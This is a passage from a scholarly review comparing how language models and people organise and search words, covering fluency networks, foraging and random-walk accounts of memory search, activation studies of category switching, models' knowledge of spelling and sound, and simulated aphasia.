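Cınar and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times with new random numbers to check that the results were stable. This cannot solve the problem, because every repetition starts from the same three values. The repetitions also contradict the main analysis, in which GPT-5 and literate people differ in modularity (*p* < .001). The study reports a significant difference in only 6% of the repetitions. The values in the table fit the main analysis better.

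The best evidence for higher modularity in GPT-5 is that the gap appears in all three categories and is similar in size, between 0.09 and 0.15. Wang and colleagues and the Spanish study found a difference in the same direction. Network size could still explain some or all of the gap. By contrast, the difference in the number of words per list is very large and rests on real data from each participant and session.

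### Matching the number of words

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, avoided most of the problems with size. Their task was to list words beginning with F, so the results may not apply to animals. They gave each model the age, education and number of correct answers of each of 106 human participants, and asked it to respond as that person. They tried 34 models in 45 configurations and analysed the 21 configurations whose lists were always close to the requested length.

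People gave 476 different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest with 226, and newer models often gave fewer.

| | Different words | Named in only one list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 130 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

Qiu and colleagues also tried drawing each simulated participant's list from a randomly chosen model. The responses were still less varied than those of humans, probably because the models tended to give the same common words.

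The network comparison used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 197 words that both it and people had named. Links between words depended on which lists contained them, regardless of order. The filter always keeps 3*n* − 6 links for *n* words, here 585, so the two networks had the same number of words and links.

| | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Average path | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Clustering | 0.42 | 0.37 |

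The model's network was again less clustered than people's, but its paths were shorter, whereas Wang and colleagues found longer paths in the model. This fits the idea that size causes some of the longer paths in other studies, although the task and the rule for drawing links also differed.

Claude's network was much more clustered than random networks of the same size and density, and its paths were only slightly longer. Cınar and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that models' networks lack small-world structure. The high clustering is not strong evidence of a human-like lexicon, because the filter builds every network out of triangles and would produce high clustering with almost any data.

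The difference in clustering between people and Claude could also come from the method. If *fjord* and *ferret* appear only in one person's list, the two words have a cosine of 1, the highest possible, even if that person named them far apart. Several such words from the same list would form a tight group. People named many more of these rare words than Claude did, and any that remained among the 197 shared words could have raised human clustering. Limiting the comparison to shared words also removed 59% of the human vocabulary but only 13% of Claude's, so the human network is less complete.

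Qiu and colleagues tested the differences by drawing 1,000 random halves of each network's words. The *t* value for clustering was 19.71, but this value grows with the number of halves drawn. Drawing 10,000 would raise it to about 62 without any new data. A better test would resample the participants, because that would show whether another 106 people would produce a similar network.

### How far two human networks agree

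Rofes and colleagues estimated how much two networks differ by chance, which most comparisons with models do not do. They asked whether people connect farm animals the same way when listing only farm animals as when listing animals of any kind. The two networks shared 45 words. Of the 50 pairs of these words that were linked in at least one network, only 13 (26%) were linked in both.

Two networks built from about 50 lists each can differ in most of their links even when there is no real difference between the groups. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the lists, so that each network mixed lists from both tasks, the overlap was still usually between 24% and 33%. The result for fruits was similar, with an actual overlap of 27.5% and a range of 22% to 30% after shuffling.

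Comparisons between people's and models' fluency networks need the same check as comparisons of association networks. Wang and colleagues had only 30 human lists, so chance probably had even more influence on which links appeared. Network-wide averages such as path length may be more stable than individual links, but their stability also needs testing.

Rofes and colleagues also had a language model, a Dutch version of Mistral Small 24B from January 2025, do all six tasks 50 times, but they did not build networks from its lists. The model's average word frequency, word length and cluster size differed between broad and narrow categories in the same direction as people's. But it gave 570 different words and people gave 1,100, partly because the model's lists were shorter (3,813 words in total, compared with 5,355).

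The only fruits in the model's lists of foods were *apple* and *banana*, while people named between four and five on average. A network built from these lists would make the model appear to know almost nothing about how fruits are connected. Yet when the researchers asked for fruits directly, the model named about as many fruits as it had named foods. A word may therefore be missing from a fluency network only because it did not come up in the lists.

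### Why clustering can go either way

Low variety could make a model's network more clustered than people's in one task and less clustered in the other. An invented example has three pets (*dog*, *hamster* and *cat*) and three wild animals (*lion*, *tiger* and *bear*).

In a free-association task, the model answers each pet only with the other two pets, and each wild animal only with the other two wild animals. The model's network is two separate triangles with a clustering coefficient of 1. People give the same answers, but some also answer *cat* with *lion*. As in the earlier six-word example, one unusual link lowers the clustering coefficient, in this case from 1 to 0.78.

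In a fluency task, researchers link only consecutive words. The model always lists *dog, hamster, cat, lion, tiger, bear*, so its network is a chain with no triangles. Half the people give the same list, and the other half say *hamster, dog, cat, lion, bear, tiger*. Together, the two human lists contain every link within each group, plus cat–lion, so they produce the same network as people's associations.

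| Clustering coefficient | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | 0.78 | 1 |
| Lists | 0.78 | 0 |

The model's answers are less varied than people's in both tasks. This raises clustering in the association task by removing unusual answers, but lowers it in the fluency task by removing the variation in order that creates triangles. The model's fluency network also has longer paths, averaging 2.33 steps against 1.8 for people, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding. The example does not reproduce their result for modularity, which is slightly lower for the model (0.30 against 0.36).

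This is a conjecture about what happens in real data. It requires models to repeat the order of words as well as the words themselves. Some results also count against it as a full explanation. Qiu and colleagues ignored order, and Claude's clustering was still lower than people's. Cınar and colleagues used order, and GPT-5's clustering was higher than that of literate people in two of three categories.

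The contrast between the tasks is also less clear than it first seems. Claude 3.5 Haiku's association network for words about morality had lower clustering than the human one and, as in Wang and colleagues' fluency networks, longer paths. A conference poster by Siew (2025), *Semantic Organization of Human-Generated Word Associations ...*, likewise reports that human association networks are more efficiently organised than models', which usually means shorter paths.

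Researchers could test the explanation by giving one current model and one group of people both tasks, using the same animals. They would need to cut the lists to the same length and build each fluency network twice, once from neighbouring words and once without regard to order. If repeated orders are the cause, the model's clustering should be well below people's in the first version and much closer to theirs in the second. Shuffling the words within each group of related animals in the model's lists should also raise its clustering towards the human level.

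## How people and models move from one word to the next

When a person lists animals, the order and timing of the words give information about how they search their memory. A network built from many lists leaves this information out. People tend to name related animals in runs, such as *dog, cat, hamster*, and then jump to a different kind, such as *lion, zebra*. Psychologists call the runs **clusters** and the jumps **switches**. Language models' lists have both. Psychologists still dispute what causes this pattern in people, which makes it harder to tell whether models search as people do.

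### Searching memory as animals forage

Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, proposed that people search memory the way animals search for food. A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more and more slowly, and at some point it does better to fly to another bush. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, the bird should leave when its rate of finding food on the bush falls to its average rate overall, counting travel time. If *g*(*t*) is the amount found in time *t* on one bush, the average rate is

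*R* = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + travel time),

and the best *t* is the one that makes *R* as large as possible.

In memory, the bushes are groups of related words. Suppose a person takes 4 seconds to think of a new group, then 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds to think of successive words in it.

| Words named before leaving | Total time (seconds) | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
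| 4 | 15 | 0.27 |

The best policy is to leave after three words, which gives one word every 3.3 seconds on average. The fourth word would take 5 seconds, longer than the average.

Hills and colleagues tested this on 141 American students, who typed as many animals as they could in three minutes and named 36.8 on average. The researchers identified switches between clusters using 22 overlapping categories from earlier research, such as pets and water animals. An animal starts a new cluster if it shares no category with the one before it.

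The response times fitted the theory. Students took longer than their average to produce the first word of a cluster and much less time to produce the second, and their times then rose back towards the average. For 132 of the 141 students, the time for the last word before a switch did not differ significantly from their average. This last result is limited support, because each test used only one student's switches and could easily miss a moderate difference.

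Students whose last word in a cluster took close to their average time also named more animals, but arithmetic alone could produce this result. Someone who names 20 animals in three minutes averages 9 seconds per animal, and someone who names 45 averages 4 seconds. If both stay in a cluster until a word takes 25% longer than their average, that word's time differs from the average by 2.25 seconds for the slower person and 1 second for the faster one.

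Hills and colleagues also tried to predict which animal a student would name next. They measured similarity with BEAGLE, a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it in Wikipedia. One version of their model always based its predictions on how common an animal was and how similar it was to the previous one. Another ignored similarity at switches. The second version did better for 85 students when switches were defined by category, and for 131 when a switch was any point where similarity dipped. The larger number follows partly from the definition, because ignoring similarity exactly where it is low is bound to improve the fit.

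### The random-walk account

Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) showed in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* that the same timing can arise without any decision to switch. They simulated a walker on a network built from the South Florida association norms, which contained 165 usable animals. The walker starts at *animal*, follows links at random, and reports each animal the first time it reaches it. The number of steps between one new animal and the next represents the response time.

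The six-word network from the start of this report shows why the pauses occur. From *dog*, a random walker needs 2 steps on average to reach *cat*, but 9 to reach *milk*, which is only one link further. The walker keeps returning to the pet words before it crosses the single link to the dairy words.

In the full simulations, the walkers, like the students, were slow to reach the first animal of a cluster and quick to reach the second. Even a walker that used only the animals' category memberships reproduced this pattern, but one that used BEAGLE similarities did not. In the BEAGLE simulation too, walkers whose times for the last animal in a cluster were closer to their average time named more animals, so this relationship is not evidence of a good search strategy.

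Jones, Hills and Todd (2015) objected in their reply, *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, that free association already involves searching memory. How often people say *cat* after *dog* in an association test naturally predicts how often they say it after *dog* in a list. A simple walk may succeed on a network built from these associations because the complicated part of the search is already in the data. They compared this to the 18th-century chess-playing "automaton" that had a person hidden inside.

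Other researchers answered this objection by learning the network from text. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) reports that a random walk reproduced the pattern both on such a network and on one built from the word information that Hills and colleagues had used. Miscevic, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2017), in *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model*, obtained the pattern from a network that grew step by step as a program learned words from speech to children. But they had to choose how similar two words must be to share a link, and most of the possible settings failed to match the human data.

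In *Comparing models of semantic fluency*, Avery and Jones (2018) tested the foraging and random-walk models with the same word similarities. Both models reproduced the timing of the students' responses, but the foraging model better predicted their actual word sequences, however strict the rule for linking words. Jones also helped propose the foraging theory. In *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*, Moore (2025) also favors the foraging theory, arguing that modern embeddings can approximate human search without complex rules for accepting a word. But success with simple rules fits the random-walk account at least as well.

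Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, agreed that predicting switches cannot separate the two accounts. They instead had each method generate 1,000 lists and scored how many of the words, pairs and triples also occurred in the students' lists. One method was Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023.

| Source of the lists | Overlap with the students' lists | Share of moves that were switches |
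|---|---|---|
| Random walk on associations | .079 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | .036 | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, favouring animals that students named often | .214 | 39% |
| Students | .220 | 45% |

Without a preference for popular animals, Llama 2 switched more often than people and produced the least human-like lists in the table. Adding that preference brought its score almost to the human level. Heineman and colleagues took this as support for the foraging theory, because that theory also gives common animals a special role. But the popularity information came from the same 141 lists that they used for scoring. The random walk did not use this information, so comparing it with the adjusted Llama 2 is not fair.

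### One network, different lists

The list of words a person or program produces depends both on how the words are linked and on how the person or program searches those links. Abbott and colleagues showed that the same kind of search gives different results on different networks. Heineman and colleagues kept the similarities between animals fixed and changed only the search.

| How the program chose the next animal | Overlap with the students' lists |
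|---|---|
| Always the most similar animal | .18 |
| At random, strongly favouring similar animals (temperature 0.1) | .12 |
| At random, favouring them less (temperature 0.9) | .06 |
| Any linked animal, with equal probability | .08 |

The overlap changed threefold even though the links between the words stayed the same. Typical lists score higher than varied ones, so always choosing the most similar animal may not be the most human-like way to search.

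A difference between people's lists and a model's may therefore come from the search rather than the lexicon. If a model always lists animals in the same order, a network built from its lists will lack many links, even if the model would produce those links in another task. Temperature is part of the search because it changes which words a model writes without changing what it has learned. Free association has the same problem because, as Jones and colleagues point out, producing a response also requires a search.

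### Three models at eight temperatures

In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) tried to compare human and model searches directly. The human lists came from 82 people in the SNAFU dataset, who had three minutes to name animals. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which is still among the best models. Each role-played the 30 occupations from the study by Wang and colleagues at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. Instead of a time limit, the researchers gave the models target lengths drawn at random from the lengths of the human lists.

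The researchers converted the words into embeddings with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and calculated three measures:

- **Distance to next** is the average size of a step. It compares the embedding of the list so far with the embedding of the list after one more word, for example "cat" with "cat dog".
- **Entropy** is meant to show how unpredictable the steps are. The researchers labelled each step high or low, depending on whether it was above or below the median for that list, and calculated the entropy of the labels, adjusted for the number of steps.
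- **Distance to centroid** is how far the animals in a list are, on average, from the centre of that list. This measure uses a separate embedding for each animal.

People scored higher than every model on all three measures. The table gives the estimated differences, averaged over temperatures.

| Model minus people | Entropy | Distance to next | Distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.211 | −0.106 | −0.025 |
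| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.187 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| GPT-4o | −0.192 | −0.085 | −0.058 |

Paris-Colombo and colleagues concluded that people explore more widely and less predictably, while models stay close to their previous answers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier studies of networks had found that models' words were more spread out than people's.

The entropy result is hard to explain, because splitting the steps at the median always makes about half of them high. A list of 36 animals has 35 steps, so with the median step assigned to one side, 17 fall on one side and 18 on the other. The entropy is then 0.999 bits, whether a person or a model wrote the list. If the adjustment divides this by the number of steps or its logarithm, the result depends only on the list's length, so neither version could show that people are less predictable than models on lists of equal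 length. The measure comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and its full formula may also take the order of the high and low steps into account. If it does, people and models could differ, but the measure would still have another problem.

That problem is that steps shrink as the list grows, because one more word changes a long text less than a short one. Suppose the embedding of a list is simply the average of its words' embeddings, and all the words are equally unrelated. The step from *t* words to *t* + 1 words is then

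1 − √( *t* / (*t* + 1) ),

which is 0.29 for the first step, 0.05 for the tenth and 0.01 for the thirty-fifth, even though every jump between words is the same size. Most of the high steps would come early in the list and most of the low ones late, for people and models alike. An entropy based on their order would partly measure how smoothly the steps shrink.

The shrinking also affects distance to next. By the same formula, the average step is 0.073 for a list of 20 words and 0.044 for a list of 40. The average therefore depends on list length, although Paris-Colombo and colleagues describe it as independent. It would be independent only if they compared single words, as Hills and colleagues did. The target lengths should have kept the models' lists about as long as people's, but Paris-Colombo and colleagues do not report the actual lengths of the models' lists.

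Distance to centroid has neither problem, so the best-supported result is that models name a narrower range of animals than people do. But this measure doesn't depend on the order in which the animals are named, so it provides no evidence about how a model moves from one to the next.

The results for individual temperatures are erratic. GPT-4o's step size did not differ significantly from people's at 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but it did at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. This is more likely due to chance than to temperature, since each setting had only about 30 lists. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting matched people on all three measures, but Gemini at 0.6 seems to be an exception, since they describe it as human-like on each one.

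### Reading candidate words inside a model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside an open model before it writes a word. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) did this in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* with five small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 9B and 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All are far less capable than today's best models. Each model listed animals 100 times. The models' average list length ranged from 36 to 65 animals, and their average cluster size from 2.2 to 3.2. Todd also helped develop the foraging theory.

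A language model processes text in a series of layers, and these models have between 25 and 42. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and only the final numbers become probabilities for the next token. To interpret the earlier numbers, Leckie and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a change in an inner layer would alter the final numbers, and from this gives every token a score at that layer. A high score roughly means the model is inclined to write that word or something related to it. For example, *red* may score highly when a model is about to answer that the fourth planet is Mars. The researchers had no ready-made lens for Llama 3.2 3B, so they used the method on only four of the models.

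All five models gave the next word a lower probability before a switch than within a cluster. Heineman and colleagues had similarly found that when Llama 2 7B Chat was given the students' lists, its uncertainty about the next animal rose sharply where the students had switched. Leckie and colleagues compare this with people's pauses before a switch.

#### Running out of candidates

If a model searches in patches, it should switch categories when it runs out of candidates from the current one. Leckie and colleagues took the 25 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch. In the middle layers, the correlations were between −.33 and −.41, so the count explains about 11 to 16% of the variation in switching.

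Some of this would happen anyway, because every category has fewer unused animals as the list gets longer. The researchers therefore checked whether the candidates inside the model predicted switches better than a count of the category's unused animals. The candidates were the better predictor in three of the four models, but not in Qwen.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, however, the advantage was reliable only in the last fifth of the layers, where the next word is nearly determined. If that word is going to be *eagle*, few sea animals should remain among the top candidates. Gemma 2 9B had a clear advantage in every part of the model except the last fifth. Gemma 2 2B also had an advantage in its middle layers when the researchers counted 15 candidates instead of 25, but not when they counted five.

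#### Category labels

The Jacobian lens also scores words that the model never writes. Leckie and colleagues tracked category labels such as *water* and *Africa* and found that a label's score rose before the model switched to that category and peaked at the switch. The scores of unrelated labels also rose beforehand, then dropped. They suggest that the categories compete and the winner suppresses the rest.

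The evidence that a model selects a category in advance is modest. In Gemma 2 9B, the right category label scored 0.16 higher than unrelated labels one animal before the switch and 1.71 higher at the switch. In Gemma 2 2B, the differences were 0.12 and 1.78. Most of the gap appears only when the model produces the new animal, and *water* could score highly at that point just because *shark* is a sea animal.

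#### Changing the activations

Leckie and colleagues changed these activations to test whether they cause switches, which correlations cannot show. While a model was in the middle of a cluster, they added numbers to its activations to push them towards another category. Numbers based on the category's animals made Gemma 2 9B switch to that category up to 68% of the time, and numbers based on a label such as *water* did so up to 45% of the time. The result for labels is more informative because pushing a middle layer towards *water* works only if the model connects the label with the animals in that category, whereas pushing a late layer towards *shark* and *whale* is close to telling the model which words to write.

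The researchers also looked for a pattern that signals a switch in any category. They trained a simple classifier on the activations just before each word and tested it on categories it had not seen in training. Given one moment before a switch and one within a cluster, it could tell them apart 72% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing the activations in the direction that signalled a switch raised the model's switching rate from 29% to 70%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 7%. Random pushes of the same size had less effect. The other models responded less consistently, and pushing Llama 3.1 8B away from switching had little effect.

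This is the strongest evidence that switching in these models is not just a by-product of how words are linked, because a random walker has no internal signal that a switch is coming. But the signal might represent uncertainty in general, since models are also less certain before a switch. In the published example, pushing the model towards switching gave *Wolf, Sloth, Octopus, Owl, Jellyfish*, which looks almost random. Pushing it the other way gave a list of farm animals that included *cow* and *goat* several times each, so the model switched less partly by repeating animals, despite the instruction to name different ones. Leckie and colleagues suggest testing the same direction in other tasks, which would help show whether it represents switching or general uncertainty.

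#### Whether this is human-like search

Leckie and colleagues did not test people and drew their parallels with humans from earlier research. In one brain-scanning study they cite, activity in the hippocampus and part of the cerebellum rose gradually during a cluster and was higher at switches. In the models, the signal for switching also rose during a cluster, but brain activity and a model's activations are too different for this similarity to show that the mechanism is the same.

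Foraging theory also explains when to leave a cluster, by weighing the time spent there against the time needed to find another. A language model has no such trade-off, because after *whale* it produces *shark* no faster than *eagle*. Leckie and colleagues did not test whether the models left clusters at the best moment, and it is unclear what that moment would be when switching takes no extra time. Models may switch as they do because they learned from text written by people, who do need time to search. The results therefore show that models keep track of categories and can signal a coming switch, but not that models and people search for words for the same reasons.

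### From word fragments to whole words

The Jacobian lens scores individual tokens, but many animal names consist of several tokens. Leckie and colleagues identified these names by their first token and left them out when they computed the numbers used to change activations. Xiao and colleagues had faced the same problem when they tried to read associations from probabilities and got fragments such as *un* and *ther*. Both cases raise the question of whether a model has anything like an entry for a whole word.

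Research on what some call the **inner lexicon** suggests that language models represent whole words even when their input splits those words into fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren, Reif and colleagues (2024) found that models combine the fragments into a representation of the whole word at the position of its last fragment. This happens mainly in the early and middle layers. It also works for misspelled words and for unusual splits, such as *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. When the researchers fed such a representation back into a model as if it were a single token, the model could treat it as the complete word, although it had not been trained on input of that kind.

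A model can therefore recognise more whole words than its fixed list of tokens contains. This resembles the store of words in a mental lexicon, but it does not show how those words are linked. It could, however, make the links easier to study, because researchers could compare the representations of whole words such as *hippopotamus* and *crocodile* instead of testing only words that are single tokens.

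## Words linked by sound and spelling

People's lexicons link words by sound and spelling as well as by meaning. Some of the best evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. When shown a picture of a cat, they may say *dog*, which is close in meaning, or *mat*, which is close only in sound. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tests a theory in which a speaker first chooses a word from competitors with similar meanings and then assembles its sounds. In this theory, damage to the first stage leads to errors like *dog*, and damage to the second leads to errors like *mat*.

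Language models read tokens instead of letters or sounds, so they have to learn about a word's form (its spelling and sound) indirectly. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that they learn a good deal about it. There is much less evidence that one word leads them to another with a similar form, as it does for people.

### Form in free association

Even people rarely link words by sound or spelling in free association. In *How Human-Like are Word Associations in Generative Models?*, Brglez, Vintar and Žagar (2024) sorted 996 human responses to 50 Slovene cues into four types. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

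| Type | Link between cue and response | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Same meaning, same category or another conceptual link | *car*–*automobile* | 52% |
| Position | The words occur near each other in phrases | *duty*–*free* | 32% |
| Form | The words look or sound alike, or differ by a prefix or ending | *favor*–*flavor* | 6% |
| Erratic | No visible link | *death*–*why are bananas yellow* | 10% |

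The types overlap. For example, *dangerous* and *danger* share both form and meaning. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, with an average score of .51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Brglez and colleagues also sorted the responses of three small models to ten cues. They had trained these models, all based on the older T5 design, on human associations. Between 47% and 61% of the models' responses had no visible link to the cue. Another 2 or 3% were linked to it by form, compared with 2% of people's responses to the same ten cues. The human figure is lower than the 6% above, perhaps because it covers only these cues. If each model gave about 20 responses per cue, as people did, 2% is only about four responses, too few to show whether models and people use form equally often.

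The follow-up with newer models, *The truth is no diaper*, did not count the types, but its examples suggest a difference between humans and models. Several of the unusual human responses depend on rhyme. One person answered *srečen* (happy) with *lonec* (pot), probably because of a Slovene rhyme about a happy ending and a broken pot. The models tended to answer with a word from the same family, such as *danger* for *dangerous*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up the word *nezmaga* (non-victory) in response to *defeat*. Words in a family share meaning as well as form, so these answers are not evidence that models link words by sound alone.

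### How models learn spelling

A model receives *cat* and *mat* as separate entries from its list of tokens, and the entries don't show that the words share two letters. The program that divides text into tokens joins letters that often occur together, whatever they sound like. It may split *musical* into *mus* and *ical*, although the syllables are *mu*, *si* and *cal*.

Models can still spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that Llama 3 8B spelled out 94% of tokens correctly after seeing three examples, while the weakest of their four models managed 59%. They also trained a probe, a small program that extracts information from a model's internal numbers, to predict letters from a token's embedding. In three of the four models, the probe predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell with each later letter. The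 models seem to compute the later letters in their upper layers.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on ordinary and altered English, then tested whether a probe could tell if a token contained a given letter. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Tokens can be parts of words | Tokens are whole words |
|---|---|---|
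| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each word always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Each letter replaced at random every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, the model's knowledge of their letters disappears if the spellings are random, so it must come from regular connections between spelling and use. For instance, a word that behaves like a past-tense verb probably contains an *e* and a *d*. When tokens are parts of words, some knowledge remains even if the letters are random, because the splitting rules give clues. If the program that splits the words joins *t* and *h* whenever it can, a token ending in *t* will seldom come before one starting with *h* in the same word.

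### Rhymes and syllables

Models also learn how words sound from text. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a probe to read a word's sounds from its embedding in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and it was right for about 96% of words. The same probe scored 42% on random numbers, which contain no information about sound, so part of the 96% probably reflects memorised words or lenient scoring.

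Their second experiment gives stronger evidence that the model uses the sound information when it rhymes. They asked the model for rhymes with *leet* and shifted the word's embedding away from its own vowel and towards the vowel in *let*. As the shift grew, the model's rhymes tended to change to words with the new vowel.

Tokenization makes it harder for language models to represent how words sound. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) tested whether a probe could tell rhymes such as *night* and *kite* from non-rhymes such as *cough* and *tough*. Its best score on Llama 3.1 8B was 80%, or 85% when slashes split the words into letters. The probe also reached 80% on ByT5-small, which reads text in units no larger than a letter and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. But adding slashes did not reliably help when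 the researchers asked models directly whether two words rhymed, so a model may contain information about sound that it doesn't use in its answers.

Liao and Shi also found that probes predicted the number of syllables better when a word's tokens matched its syllables. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe explained up to 94% of the variation for matching words and 79% for the others. This comparison is flawed because matching words have as many tokens as syllables, so the probe only needs to count tokens. The pronunciation results don't have this problem, and they showed a much smaller difference (39% against 35%).

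A model that correctly answers questions about pronunciations, syllable counts and rhymes may be recalling facts from dictionaries and rhyming lists. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of knowledge about how words sound, makes this objection to the main English benchmark, which uses such questions.

### Made-up words

Made-up words are useful here because a model cannot have memorised them. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) gave small models a version of lexical decision, comparing the probabilities of a real word, such as *sending*, and a similar non-word, such as *monding*, with only a space before them. A model that read single letters, with only 490,000 parameters, gave the real word the higher probability in 97.6% of pairs with common words. The best token-based model did so in 87.8%. When the words appeared in sentences,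 nearly all the models scored above 90% on common words.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which averages over a word's tokens. Suppose a real word is one token with a probability of 0.0001, and a non-word is three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1. The real word is ten times as probable overall, but the non-word gets the better score because its average probability per token is higher. This would lower accuracy most on common words, because they are often single tokens. It may explain why a token-based GPT-2 scored 35.6% on common words, worse than guessing, but 79.1% on rare ones. Letter-based models avoid the problem because the word and non-word have the same number of letters.

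Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested whether six models could apply word-formation rules to made-up words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models were about as accurate as people, and did better in languages with more speakers and therefore more text. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models show little of people's sensitivity to the parts of made-up words, whereas FastText, which builds its embeddings from sequences of letters, reliably predicts people's judgements of such words. Language models may therefore be better at applying a rule to a new word than at capturing what its form suggests to people.

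### Listing words that begin with F

In a phonemic fluency task, people have one minute to name as many words as possible that begin with a given letter. The task resembles listing animals, except that people search by form. Qiu and colleagues compared the F words of 106 English speakers with those of 34 models, tested in 45 combinations of model and settings. The 2026 version of their paper adds newer models than the 2025 version, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but all the models tested are now less capable than the best ones.

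The participants answered aloud, and the rules excluded names, numbers and the same word with different endings. They gave an average of 16.9 correct words, compared with more than 22 when they listed members of categories. People find it hard to search for words by letter because they seldom do it. For models, listing words that begin with F may be one of the easiest tests of word form, because their embeddings represent the first letter better than any other.

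#### Matching the human averages

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lists differed in length from the human ones by only 0.12 words on average. However, the prompt included the number of words each participant had given, so this mainly shows that Claude followed instructions. In one test in the 2025 version, the prompt gave only age and education, and Claude averaged 37.5 words, more than twice as many as people did.

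Both Claude and people named a word more often if it was common or if children learn it early. A third factor for people was how many other words look nearly the same, as *fun* and *fat* do to *fan*, while for Claude it was length, with shorter words named more often. Qiu and colleagues concluded that people rely more on links of form.

This conclusion is uncertain because short words usually have more look-alikes than long ones. The researchers used stepwise regression, which adds predictors only if they improve the fit. When two predictors overlap this much, small differences in the data can determine which one the regression keeps.

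#### The missing spread between individuals

No model varied as much as people did in the words it chose. As reported earlier, people gave 476 different words and Claude, the most varied model, gave 226. People's most common word, *fun*, appeared in 34 of the 106 lists, while o3-mini put *fast* in 83. Qiu and colleagues measured this concentration by fitting the formula

frequency of the word ranked *r* ≈ *C* / *r*^α,

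where *C* is a constant. A larger α means that a few words dominate. It was 0.89 for people and 1.19 for Claude, so the tenth most common word should appear about an eighth as often as the first for people, and a fifteenth as often for Claude.

Reasoning before answering did not bring the models closer to people. In Anthropic's models, it consistently reduced variety. In the 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 226 different words without reasoning at a temperature of 1, and 137 with reasoning. The effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is unclear because, without reasoning, its word count was too far from the requested number in two cases for it to stay in the main analysis. With reasoning, it always gave the requested number of words.

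Combining models did not help either. Across 1,000 random combinations, the sets of lists averaged 179 different words and never exceeded 214, fewer than Claude gave alone. The models' vocabularies were too similar. For a typical pair of configurations, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, and between Anthropic's models, 90% did.

Most of Claude's words were also in the human lists, so what it lacked was mainly the less common words that few people name.

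#### Which words occur together

Claude's network was less clustered than people's and had shorter paths, but this comparison has the weaknesses described earlier. Qiu and colleagues also compared people's lists with Claude's directly. For every pair of words, they calculated how much the lists containing one word overlapped with the lists containing the other. These values correlated at only .22 between people and Claude, which they took as further evidence that Claude organises or retrieves words differently.

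Chance could explain much of this low correlation. Each distinct word appeared fewer than four times on average in people's responses, so most pairs of words had few opportunities to occur together. The correlation between two halves of the human group might not be much higher.

Neither comparison measures sound. A person might go from *fan* to *fat* because they sound alike, or from *fish* to *fin* because they are related in meaning, and both comparisons would count the two pairs equally. Comparing the sounds of successive words in human and model lists would better test whether form guides the search.

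### Naming errors in a damaged model

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have mapped which words are sound-alike neighbours in a model's lexicon and compared the result with people's. The closest is Yang and colleagues' work on aphasia. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, an older model that can process images, by adding random noise to the connections in one layer at a time. The damaged model then named pictures from a clinical test, about 37 million times in all. For 175 pictures, the researchers compared how often the model and 88 people with aphasia made each type of error.

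The model and the patients tended to have trouble with the same pictures. For six of the eight types of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning, the correlations between them were between .32 and .50. The correlations were not reliably above zero for real words that only sounded like the right one, such as *mat* for *cat* (.11), or for made-up words unlike the right one (.08). Yang and colleagues had predicted these two weak correlations because the model has no stage that assembles sounds.

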